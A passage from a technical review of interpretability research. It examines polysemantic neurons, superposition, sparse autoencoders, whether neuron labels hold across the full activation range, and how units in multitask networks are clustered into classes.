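Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity, because it results from the random weights that training starts with. For each feature, one neuron by chance responds slightly more than the others. If training also favours sparse activity, this neuron's lead grows until it is the only one representing the feature. If the same neuron starts with the lead for two features, it may end up representing both.

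With *n* features and *m* neurons, the chance that two given features have the same leading neuron is 1/m. In the simplest model, they can share it without error if one makes its activation positive and the other makes it negative, which happens half the time. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 mixed neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Simulations of both cases roughly matched the formula.

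In those simulations, only one feature was present at a time, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. Features that sometimes occurred together would probably share neurons less often. Still, many unrelated features rarely occur together in real data, and Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental mixing.

In language models, a neuron can also look more mixed than it is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that inputs which seem to involve different concepts may share a word. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and rivers may simply be responding to the word.

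A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. It could also result from random starting weights or from features that are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The answer matters for labels because a network could in principle have given each feature its own neuron if the mixing is incidental, but not if it has more features than neurons.

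### Storing features and combining them

Superposition and nonlinear mixed selectivity can both make a neuron respond to several things, but they have different benefits. Superposition fits many features into fewer dimensions in a way that lets later neurons read each one separately. The overlap causes interference between features, which the network can tolerate if the features are rare. Nonlinear mixing spreads a few variables over more dimensions so that a linear readout can respond to their combinations.

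The triangle code has only the first benefit. Its hidden activations are weighted sums of the features, so any linear readout of them is also a weighted sum of the features. Such a readout can't compute the XOR of features 1 and 2, and neither can a linear readout of pure units.

Mixing can also make it harder to recover the original variables. In a 2015 study discussed by Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma modelled neurons that respond to an average of two stimuli. Mixing lowered a readout's accuracy at recovering the separate stimuli by more than cutting the neurons' responses to half strength did. The study did not cover readouts like the toy model's, which use a ReLU to remove interference between rare features. Its result is compatible with the benefits of nonlinear mixing, which concern responding to combinations rather than recovering separate stimuli.

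A single layer can also compute combinations of features and store the results in superposition. In a design by Hänni and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues describe, each ReLU neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. To detect features 1 and 2 together, a readout averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both. The results are in superposition because each neuron helps to detect many pairs. The average has little error as long as few features are present at once.

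A suitable layer with random weights can support such readouts, as with the randomly connected units that support XOR. Decoding a combination from a trained network therefore doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

### Clusters that are clearer than neurons

If features are directions, some directions should be easier to interpret than single neurons. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this in an image classifier and in neural recordings from monkeys. For each neuron or direction, they took the five images that activated it most and scored their visual similarity with a measure based on another image network. The measure agreed moderately well with human judgements for early layers, so they concentrated on an early layer.

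This layer, in a ResNet50 trained to classify small photographs, had 256 neurons. The researchers sorted its activation patterns into 256 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. The top images for these directions were more similar, on average, than the top images for single neurons. A program that predicted which of two new images would cause stronger activation was also more accurate for the directions than for single neurons, including when the images caused only moderate activation.

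The researchers also added together the activations of pairs of neurons. Most of the sums were harder to interpret than the clearer neuron in the pair, but many were easier.

They found similar results in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. One dataset contained responses from 449 recording sites to 1,379 images of faces and other objects, and some of its clusters responded to faces, keyboard keys or round objects. Another contained responses from 159 neurons in a face-selective area to 2,100 images of faces. An earlier analysis of those neurons had concluded that single cells represent separate, meaningful properties of faces, but Klindt and colleagues found that clusters tended to match such properties better than single cells did.

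These results support the claim that some directions are easier to label than neurons, but they are weaker evidence that superposition is the reason. Clusters in the image classifier were already more interpretable than neurons before training, when the network had not yet learned any features to store. Training shifted what the clusters responded to from simple properties, such as colour, towards the class of object.

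The comparison also favours clusters. K-means looks for groups of images that produce similar activity, and such images often look alike, whereas the neurons' axes are fixed in advance. The test does not show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Using 512 clusters worked about as well as using 256, but some of the 512 could be near-duplicates.

Similar top images are also only limited evidence that a direction stands for a feature. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for neurons.

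### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a large sample of a layer's activations. In a common version, it turns the list of activations *a* into a longer list *f*, and then uses *f* to reconstruct *a*:

f = ReLU(We a + be)

a′ = Wd f + bd

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in *f*:

‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ fi

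The penalty keeps most entries at zero, so the autoencoder describes each input with a few active entries from a large set. Many researchers call these entries features, but "latent" is more neutral, since a latent may not match a feature that the network represents. Each latent's direction is its column in *Wd*.

For the triangle code, an ideal sparse autoencoder would have three latents with the directions *W1*, *W2* and *W3*. Given the hidden activations (−0.5, 0.87), it would turn on only the second latent. A researcher would label that latent "feature 2" and wouldn't need to label either hidden unit. In practice, researchers usually label latents the way they label neurons, from the inputs that activate them most.

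A transcoder has a similar structure, but it learns to reproduce the output of a network layer, such as an MLP, from the layer's input. Each latent therefore reads one direction from the input and adds another to the output. Its label can describe a step in the layer's computation as well as a pattern in its activity.

Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters. In the image classifier that Klindt and colleagues studied, the latents of a small sparse autoencoder were more interpretable than neurons but less interpretable than k-means clusters. So even when directions are easier to label than neurons, which directions are chosen depends on the method.

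### Problems with learned directions

The choice also depends on chance, because sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different latents if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the latents were shared between runs. The shared latents are better candidates for features that the network represents. The others may still describe its activity accurately, but they are harder to treat as facts about the network, since another run would describe the same activity differently.

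Many sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, so a small reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right set. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 theoretical analysis by Cui and colleagues, in which the best solutions recovered the true features only when those features were extremely sparse.

Latents can also divide up a feature in misleading ways. In feature splitting, several latents represent what one could, such as separate latents for different dog breeds instead of one for dogs. In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose one latent responds to words beginning with S and another to the word "short". The autoencoder can reduce its penalty by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general latent silent for that word. Chanin and colleagues (2024) found gaps like this in latents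 for first letters. The general latent's strongest examples would all fit the label "begins with S", so they wouldn't reveal the exception.

Researchers had linked splitting to large autoencoders and a related fault, hedging, to small ones. In hedging, one latent blends several features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that both faults result from features that often occur together, and that both can arise in small autoencoders. If so, researchers can't avoid splitting just by using fewer latents.

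Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the activity. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the reconstructions, GPT-4's performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Some of the missing activity may not fit the assumption that each feature has one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and some concepts span several dimensions.

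Finally, good scores don't show that an autoencoder has learned the network's features. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. A latent with a convincing label may be no closer to a feature that the network uses than a neuron is. Arora and colleagues argue that neurons work about as well as latents for tracing a language model's computations.

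## Whether a label holds outside the strongest responses

The three views predict different things about a neuron's weaker responses. If single neurons stand for features, as Barlow proposed, a neuron should respond weakly to doubtful examples of its feature. If features are directions shared among neurons, a neuron should respond most to the feature whose direction lies closest to its axis, and more weakly to many unrelated features. A neuron that mixes variables may respond weakly to inputs that have only some of the properties that drive it. Most labels are based only on the strongest responses, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

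### The top of the range

The table shows an invented image-classifier neuron's activations on 100,000 photographs, 1,500 of which show trains. Its totals treat each activation as the midpoint of the range it falls in.

| Activation | Photographs | Photographs with trains | Share with trains | Total activation | Total from trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 900 | 855 |
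| 6 to 8 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 4 to 6 | 2,000 | 300 | 15% | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 2 to 4 | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Above 0, up to 2 | 40,000 | 500 | 1% | 40,000 | 500 |
| 0 | 47,500 | 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Trains account for only 6.5% of this neuron's total activation (5,455 of 83,700), though anyone who looks at its top 100 photographs will call it a train neuron. The label has some basis, since the neuron's mean activation is 3.6 for trains and 0.8 for everything else, but a moderate activation is a poor sign that a train is present.

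Whether a label holds for weak activations would matter little if the network ignored them. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether it does in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

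| Photographs included | Share of all photographs | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 100 mattered nearly eight times as much as an average one, but all 100 together accounted for only 1.5% of a channel's effect. The measure may understate the importance of the top photographs because it ignores whether a change helped or hurt, so tiny accidental changes in both directions add up across the many photographs outside the top 100. Still, the top 10% of photographs accounted for less than a third of the effect, so the rest are hard to dismiss.

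A channel's weaker responses can also be to a different subject. Channel 136, near the end of the network, responded most to snow and skiing, while its weaker responses were mainly to dogs and similar animals. Labels based on its top photographs mentioned only the snow. The two subjects may be more closely related than they look, since ImageNet has classes for dog sleds and huskies. Channel 140 responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

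The labels in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) showed a similar pattern. They tended to fit the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to them. Labels for simple properties such as colours held up better. Part of this decline is unavoidable. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, at least 90% of the images in a neuron's top 1% won't contain it, even if the neuron detects the concept perfectly. A fairer test is how strongly the neuron responds to those other images.

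### One unit, several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early warning about top examples in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a language model from 2018. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that its final layer produces at a marker in front of the text, and treated each number as a neuron. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

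Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear label, but the labels had nothing obvious in common.

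Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were chosen at random or because they most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, 27 of the 33 for random directions and 4 of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

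Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours with something in common. The four datasets also occupy different regions, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between datasets. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten activations from one dataset were weaker than all ten from the other. A label based on a single dataset can therefore describe the middle of a neuron's range while appearing to describe the top.

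To look for patterns that held over the whole range of activations, the researchers also divided each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word passed this test, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some neurons do track something consistent. The words that most often showed steady changes were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which are less memorable as labels than song titles.

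These results don't transfer directly to the neurons that researchers label today. The 768 numbers are entries in a layer's output, whose axes have no special role, so they unsurprisingly did no better than random directions. MLP neurons could do better, but the advice to check a label on more than one dataset applies to them too.

### Testing explanations for both kinds of error

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all text that fits the explanation and on no other text. The claim can be wrong about text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron (a false positive) or text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit (a false negative).

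The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's announcement gave a lower count.) To look for false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether they fitted the explanation.

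The neurons activated on only 64% of the text that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted those explanations. The F1-score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. The neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated on text that did not name a day, in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

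Higher simulation scores were not associated with fewer errors. The correlation between simulation score and F1-score was −0.1, partly because the chosen neurons all scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

The test is also strict in counting any output above zero as activation, so a faint response to an unrelated word is as much of an error as a strong one. OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The results are compatible with that claim, but they show that even the best-scoring explanations do not reliably predict when a neuron is active at all.

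A further result fits the view that neurons share features. The researchers trained a linear readout to predict, from several neurons in a layer, whether text fitted an explanation. The F1-score rose to 0.73 when the readout used the 16 neurons whose own explanations were closest in meaning to that one. It still reached 0.69 with 16 random neurons, so information about the concept was available well beyond the neurons labelled with it.

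### Sorting examples from across the range

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared units' strongest activations with a wider part of the activation range in a more recent language model, using a sorting test that needs no written label. A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads ten text excerpts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decides which unit a further excerpt belongs to. Guessing would be right half the time. The task is easy if each unit's excerpts share something that the other's lack.

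The researchers either took the ten excerpts with the strongest activations, or sorted all of a unit's stored excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each. They ran 500 trials for each setting, comparing neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the latents of a transcoder for the same layer.

The neurons did about as well as the latents with the strongest excerpts, but noticeably worse with excerpts from across the range. Many of the transcoder's latents closely match single neurons but typically fire only about a third as often. A latent may therefore be easier to interpret than its neuron partly because it does not fire in many of the cases where the neuron responds more weakly.

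"Across the range" here covers only fairly strong activations, because Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the most active in its layer, typically the top 32 to 128 out of 10,240. Even within this range, the neurons became harder to interpret. The researchers suspect from informal checks that low activations may be just as interpretable, or more so, but did not test this.

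The test is also fairly easy to pass. If a neuron responds to colours and to legal terms, ten excerpts will probably include both, and the judge can recognize a new excerpt of either kind. A low score therefore suggests that the excerpts are too varied for ten examples to cover, or that some of them have no clear subject.

### Giving one neuron several labels

If one label doesn't cover a neuron's activity, researchers can try several. *NeuronScope*, the system of cooperating AI agents, does this for language models in five steps:

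1. Collect the passages that activate the neuron most, from chatbot conversations and web pages.
2. Have an agent write a broad explanation that includes every plausible pattern.
3. Have a second agent split this explanation into single conditions, each specific enough to test.
4. Convert the conditions into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and group the similar ones.
5. Take one explanation from each group and have another agent revise it over several rounds, using its score for predicting the neuron's activations as feedback.

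A single neuron might receive one label for text about causes and a second for certain uses of prepositions. The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revising the labels raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of the Llama model, it rose from 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the improvement came within five rounds.

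These scores show that revision helps, but they don't show whether splitting does, because both versions used the same groups. The method also scores each label against its own part of the neuron's activity, which can make the task easier as the parts get smaller. Since the system starts from the strongest activations, five labels may describe the top of the range in more detail and still leave out the rest.

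Adding labels can always improve the fit to the examples already collected. In the extreme, a researcher could give a neuron a separate label for every passage that activates it, and the labels would fit those passages perfectly but predict nothing about new text. Several labels describe a neuron better than one only if together they predict its activations on new text more accurately, by enough to justify the added complexity.

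Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. It fits this sum to the neuron's activations on a sample drawn from all images, not just those that activate it most strongly. It uses up to ten concepts and adds one only if doing so improves the prediction by a set amount. On 10,000 images not used to choose the concepts, the better of the method's two versions reached an average correlation of 0.38 between predicted and actual activations for ResNet-50. Methods that give a single label scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

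The extra concepts therefore did more than overfit, but they left out most of what the neurons did. The researchers replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the classifier's errors changed. The predictions scored 0.07 on a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect.

Another check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and looked for the best label for each range. A label could combine up to three concepts with "and", "or" and "not". In the weakest range, many labels were combinations such as "black or blue or grey", and the same few recurred across many units.

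An untrained network produced the same kind of label in every range. The researchers concluded that the search returns these labels by default when activations are close to random. In a trained ResNet-18, 93% of units had default labels in the weakest range, 37% in the second-weakest and 1% or less in the top three. Most units therefore had something to label well below their strongest responses, but not in the weakest range.

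Judged by average IoU alone, the labels would seem to fit better in the weakest range (0.27) than in the strongest (0.09). IoU is higher in the weakest range because common colours and weak activations both cover large parts of an image and so overlap easily.

Where the labels were meaningful, those for different activation ranges did not always name unrelated things. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Weaker activations often covered the surroundings of the object that caused the strongest ones. Both patterns fit the idea that weaker responses come from less clear examples of the same thing. But another unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges.

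La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged about 85% polysemantic over the full range of activations. An earlier study by Mu and Andreas, which looked only at the strongest activations, found 31%. But labelling five ranges instead of one gives two labels more chances to look unrelated. If each range had an independent 31% chance of revealing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would count as polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues also describe their judgements as subjective. The remaining 15% or so of their units, which had related concepts in every range, are the best candidates for neurons with a single label.

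Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped each neuron's inputs by which other neurons in the layer were active at the same time. For each of 50 random neurons, they collected up to 4,096 strong activations and sorted them into 16 clusters with k-means. A language model then read excerpts from two clusters of the same neuron and matched a new excerpt to one of them. It was right 93% of the time.

One neuron responded to "red", to transparency, and to words about displaying, appearing and being visible. Several of these relate to being seen, so some could be parts of one broader meaning. The neuron also responded to "redirect", which shares only its first letters with "red".

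The high accuracy shows that the clusters differ in content, but not that each neuron has 16 meanings, because k-means returns 16 clusters whatever the data. A neuron that responded only to days of the week could have one cluster from sports reports and another from business news. A judge could easily tell the two clusters apart, although "days of the week" would be the right label for both. Running the same test on neurons with a well-established single meaning would show how much of the 93% accuracy comes from ordinary differences in context.

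A second test gives somewhat stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the excerpts from each cluster with the top examples for the four other neurons most closely associated with that cluster. The judge still matched new excerpts correctly 76% of the time, so the other active neurons helped to identify which of the neuron's clusters an excerpt belonged to. One would expect this if features are spread over several neurons, but the other neurons could also be active simply because of the text's topic.

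### The low end

A neuron's lowest outputs can be as informative as its highest. Many cells in the visual cortex fire at a moderate rate even when an animal sees a blank grey screen, so their activity can fall as well as rise. Researchers using digital twins like those of Lad and colleagues classed 315 of 443 neurons in macaque area V1 and 168 of 205 in V4 as "non-sparse", meaning that their activity varied gradually across photographs. The others responded strongly to a few photographs and hardly at all to the rest.

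For the non-sparse neurons, the photographs that produced the least activity resembled one another about as much as those that produced the most. These neurons therefore had a non-preferred feature as well as a preferred one. The two features had no consistent relation, so neither could be predicted from the other.

The researchers then scored 200,000 images by their similarity to a V4 neuron's most activating image and to its least activating one. In many non-sparse neurons, activity rose steadily with similarity to the most activating image and fell with similarity to the least activating one. Together, the two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variation in these neurons' predicted activity, compared with 4% when the researchers used random images instead. For the sparse neurons, the two similarities explained 13%, and similarity to the least activating image contributed almost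 nothing.

A label that names only the preferred feature may therefore suit a sparse neuron but describe just one end of a non-sparse neuron's range. Adding a label for the other end helps, but the two labels still leave most of the variation unexplained. These figures also come from predicted activity. As a partial check, the researchers looked at recorded responses to the test image for which each twin predicted the weakest response. For non-sparse neurons, those responses were generally below the resting rate.

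Artificial neurons can have two meaningful ends for a different reason. Many current language models use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) · u

Here *g* and *u* are two different weighted sums of the same inputs. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If *g* and *u* are both 3, the activation is about 9. If *g* is 3 and *u* is −3, it is about −9. If both are −3, it is close to 0.

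Reversing an input that causes a strong positive activation therefore doesn't cause a strong negative one, which needs an input that makes *g* large and *u* strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the input directions for the two signs are nearly at right angles in the models they examined, so a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations can represent unrelated things. The formula doesn't require them to be related, although they are in the neuron that Choi and colleagues labelled with eastern places at one end and the Pacific Northwest at the other.

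Positive and negative activations are opposites only in their effect. The neuron adds the same direction to the layer's output with the sign reversed, so a negative activation suppresses the words that a positive one directly promotes. Strong activations of the two signs are about equally common, so a label based only on the highest values would leave out about half of a typical neuron's strong responses. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units in the sorting test, one for each sign.

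## Whether units fall into classes, and which units are left out

A label such as "face neuron" suggests a class of similar units. If a network's units fall into separate groups, we can infer something about each unit from its group's label. If units instead vary continuously, researchers choose where to draw the line between "face neurons" and the rest. They can look for groups by clustering units, but the result depends on how they measure selectivity and which units they remove first.

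### Sorting units by task

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues ran such a test on recurrent networks with 256 units. They trained each network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to monkeys. In the Go task, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus, and in the Anti task it responds in the opposite direction. In a decision-making task called DM 1, it receives two stimuli and responds in the direction of the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay, or a context that determines which of two kinds of stimulus to ignore. A separate "rule" input indicates which task to perform.

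The researchers sorted the units in seven steps:

1. Run the trained network on many stimuli from each task, with the noise in its units switched off.
2. At each time step after the stimulus appears, compute the variance of a unit's activation across the stimuli. The average over time is the unit's task variance, TV.
3. Keep only "active" units, whose task variances add up to more than 0.001 over all the tasks.
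4. Divide each unit's task variances by the largest of them, so that every unit has a peak of 1.
5. Group the units with k-means, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 30.
6. Choose the number of clusters with the highest average silhouette score. A unit's score is 1 − (average distance to units in its own cluster / average distance to units in the nearest other cluster).
7. Lesion each cluster in turn by setting its units' outgoing weights to zero, and test the network on every task.

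Task variance measures how much a unit's output varies across the stimuli in a task, not how active the unit is. A unit that outputs 0, 2 and 4 for three stimuli has a variance of about 2.7, while a unit that outputs 3 for all of them has a variance of 0. Task variance also doesn't depend on which stimulus produces the largest response, so two units in the same cluster may respond most to opposite directions. The clusters therefore group units by the tasks they take part in, not by their preferred input.

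In one example network, the researchers found about 15 clusters of units. Lesions showed that one cluster was specialized for Anti tasks, and that two others were each specialized for decisions about one kind of stimulus. Another helped compare stimuli, with or without a delay between them. The best labels for these clusters would name a process that several tasks share, rather than a single task.

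### The effect of the activation function

To see how general this was, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, each with a different combination of activation function, architecture, starting weights, penalty on large weights and penalty on high activity. The four activation functions were ReLU, Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), Tanh (which levels off at −1 and 1) and ReTanh (Tanh with negative values replaced by zero).

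The activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. Over 80% of the Softplus and ReLU networks had more than five clusters, while about 80% of the Tanh and ReTanh networks had only two. Two was the minimum the procedure allowed, so these networks may have had no real groups.

None of the networks with the simpler of the two architectures learned all 20 tasks with Tanh or ReTanh, so the results for those functions come only from the other architecture, which uses gates to control how units update. The difference in the number of clusters could therefore be due to architecture. But architecture had much less effect on that number among Softplus and ReLU networks, so the activation function is still the more likely cause.

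For a closer look at two tasks, A and B, the researchers computed each unit's fractional task variance:

FTV = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

A score near 1 means the unit distinguishes stimuli almost only in task A, a score near −1 means it does so almost only in task B, and 0 means it does so equally in both. In Softplus networks, most scores for DM 1 and Anti were near 1 or −1, with few in between. For DM 1 and its context-dependent version, the scores formed one broad peak around 0. The same network can therefore have two clear classes of units for one pair of tasks and none for another.

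Yang and colleagues also randomly rotated the activity of Softplus networks, which mixes the units without losing information, and recomputed the scores. The distributions of scores changed clearly, so the groups in these networks depend on scoring the individual units rather than random mixtures of them.

### Near-silent units

Both FTV and the normalization in step 4 discard a unit's overall level of activity, so the three invented units below have the same scores despite very different task variances.

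| Unit | TV(A) | TV(B) | Sum | After normalization | FTV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 | 1 and 0.05 | 0.90 |

All three look like specialists for task A, although the variance of unit 2's activation is 1,000 times smaller than unit 1's, which makes its standard deviation about 32 times smaller. Only a threshold can separate them, and its value affects which units are left out. The threshold of 0.001 removes unit 3 if that unit does nothing in other tasks, but it keeps unit 2.

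Near-silent units are especially likely to look specialized. Softplus is almost flat for strongly negative inputs, but its slope still varies by large factors there. Suppose a unit's total input averages −6 in task A and −8 in task B, with the same small fluctuations in both. Softplus is about seven times steeper at −6 than at −8, so the unit's task variance is about 54 times larger in task A, and its FTV is 0.96. If the averages were 6 and 8 instead, the FTV would be about 0, because softplus is almost a straight line for strongly positive inputs.

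If many units are near-silent, excluding them could change the conclusion about the whole network. Suppose 100 of 256 units are clearly active and 30 of those are specialists, while 140 of the 156 near-silent units also score as specialists. Specialists make up 30% of the units if the researcher excludes the near-silent ones and 66% if the researcher includes them.

Yang and colleagues had good reason to exclude units with low task variance, because every unit in their networks received random noise during training and normal operation, so the activity of the low-variance units mostly reflected noise. They report that the results did not depend strongly on the threshold for exclusion.

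A unit with low activity can still be important. In a ReLU network without noise, one can divide a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. The network's output stays the same, but the unit's task variance falls by a factor of 10,000. A threshold on task variance might then exclude a unit that the network relies on.

The procedure also leaves out units whose activation depends only on which task the network is performing. Such a unit has the same activation for every stimulus within a task, so all its task variances are zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis excludes these units, even though the label "task neuron" would describe them very well.

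### Selection errors

Neuroscientists usually use a statistical test to decide which cells to exclude, and the test can make a class appear where there is none. If the activity of 1,000 units is only noise, about 50 of them will pass a test for selectivity at the 5% level. A researcher who reports only those 50 will seem to have found a small group of selective units.

Noise units can seem specialized when a researcher selects them with two tests. Suppose the researcher tests 1,000 noise units for selectivity to colour and, independently, to shape, with a 5% false-positive rate for each test, and keeps any unit that passes either one. About 95 units will pass exactly one test, and two or three will pass both. Nearly all the units kept will look like pure colour cells or pure shape cells, although none of them responds to anything.

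A separate error is to use the same data to choose units and to display their selectivity. Suppose a researcher picks the 5% of units that seem to prefer task A most strongly, then plots their average preference from the same trials. If all the variation between units is noise, the chosen units will average about two standard deviations above zero on those trials, but about zero on new trials. If real differences and noise contribute equally to the variation, their average preference will shrink by about half on new trials.

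The usual remedy is to choose on some trials and measure on others. Federman, Romano and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex*, a study of neurons in mice that had learned to link smells and places with rewards. For each neuron, they chose the combination of variables that best predicted its activity on trials not used to fit the model. An extra variable that only matched noise in the fitting trials would not usually improve those predictions.

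Assigning cells to variables can also unintentionally remove some cells from a comparison. Onken and colleagues show this with simulated cells, some of which vary continuously between two variables, X and Y, while a separate group encodes a third, Z. A researcher assigns each cell to the variable that best explains its activity. Some cells midway between X and Y fit Z best, so they drop out of the comparison. The remaining cells show a statistically significant gap in the middle, as if X and Y had separate classes of cells, although the simulation filled that range evenly. Earlier work on the juice experiment had used such gaps as evidence for classes.

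Readers can judge a claim about classes of units only if they know what the researchers left out. A report should therefore give:

- the number of units before and after each exclusion
- the rule for excluding units, including the threshold and whether the researchers set it before they saw the clusters
- whether they chose units and measured their selectivity on separate data
- how the number of clusters and the share of specialists change with a higher or lower threshold
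- any kinds of unit that the measure misses altogether, such as units that signal only the task
- in an artificial network, what happens to performance when the researchers remove all the excluded units together

The last item directly checks whether the excluded units were idle. If performance falls, the classes describe only part of the network.

### Groups that do not line up with units

Some networks without clear classes of units may still have separate parts. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks similar to those of Yang and colleagues. They computed variance separately for each task period, such as stimulus, memory and response, because a network may do something different in each.

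This produced finer classes. In a Softplus network, one group of units was active when the network had to respond immediately to a new stimulus, and another when it responded from memory. A measure averaged over the whole task could miss this distinction. Lesioning one cluster reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response.

The number of classes was partly a choice. Driscoll and colleagues used hierarchical clustering, which arranges units in a branching tree. They describe the level at which they cut the tree into groups as arbitrary, and for two of their lesions they combined neighbouring clusters. The same unit could therefore get a broad or a narrow label, depending on where one cuts the tree.

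Like Yang and colleagues, they found much less specialization among the units of Tanh networks. They argue that a network needs to use directions at right angles to each other for computations that might interfere, which favours separate groups of units if activations can't be negative. Two activity patterns are at right angles when the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If no entries are negative, this requires that no unit is active in both patterns. But the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both units are active in each.

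This plausibly explains the difference between Softplus and Tanh, but it doesn't easily explain the ReTanh networks. Their activations can't be negative either, yet most of them had the minimum number of clusters. Yang and colleagues emphasized that ReLU and Softplus also both have outputs that can keep growing, and said that the reason for the difference was still unknown.

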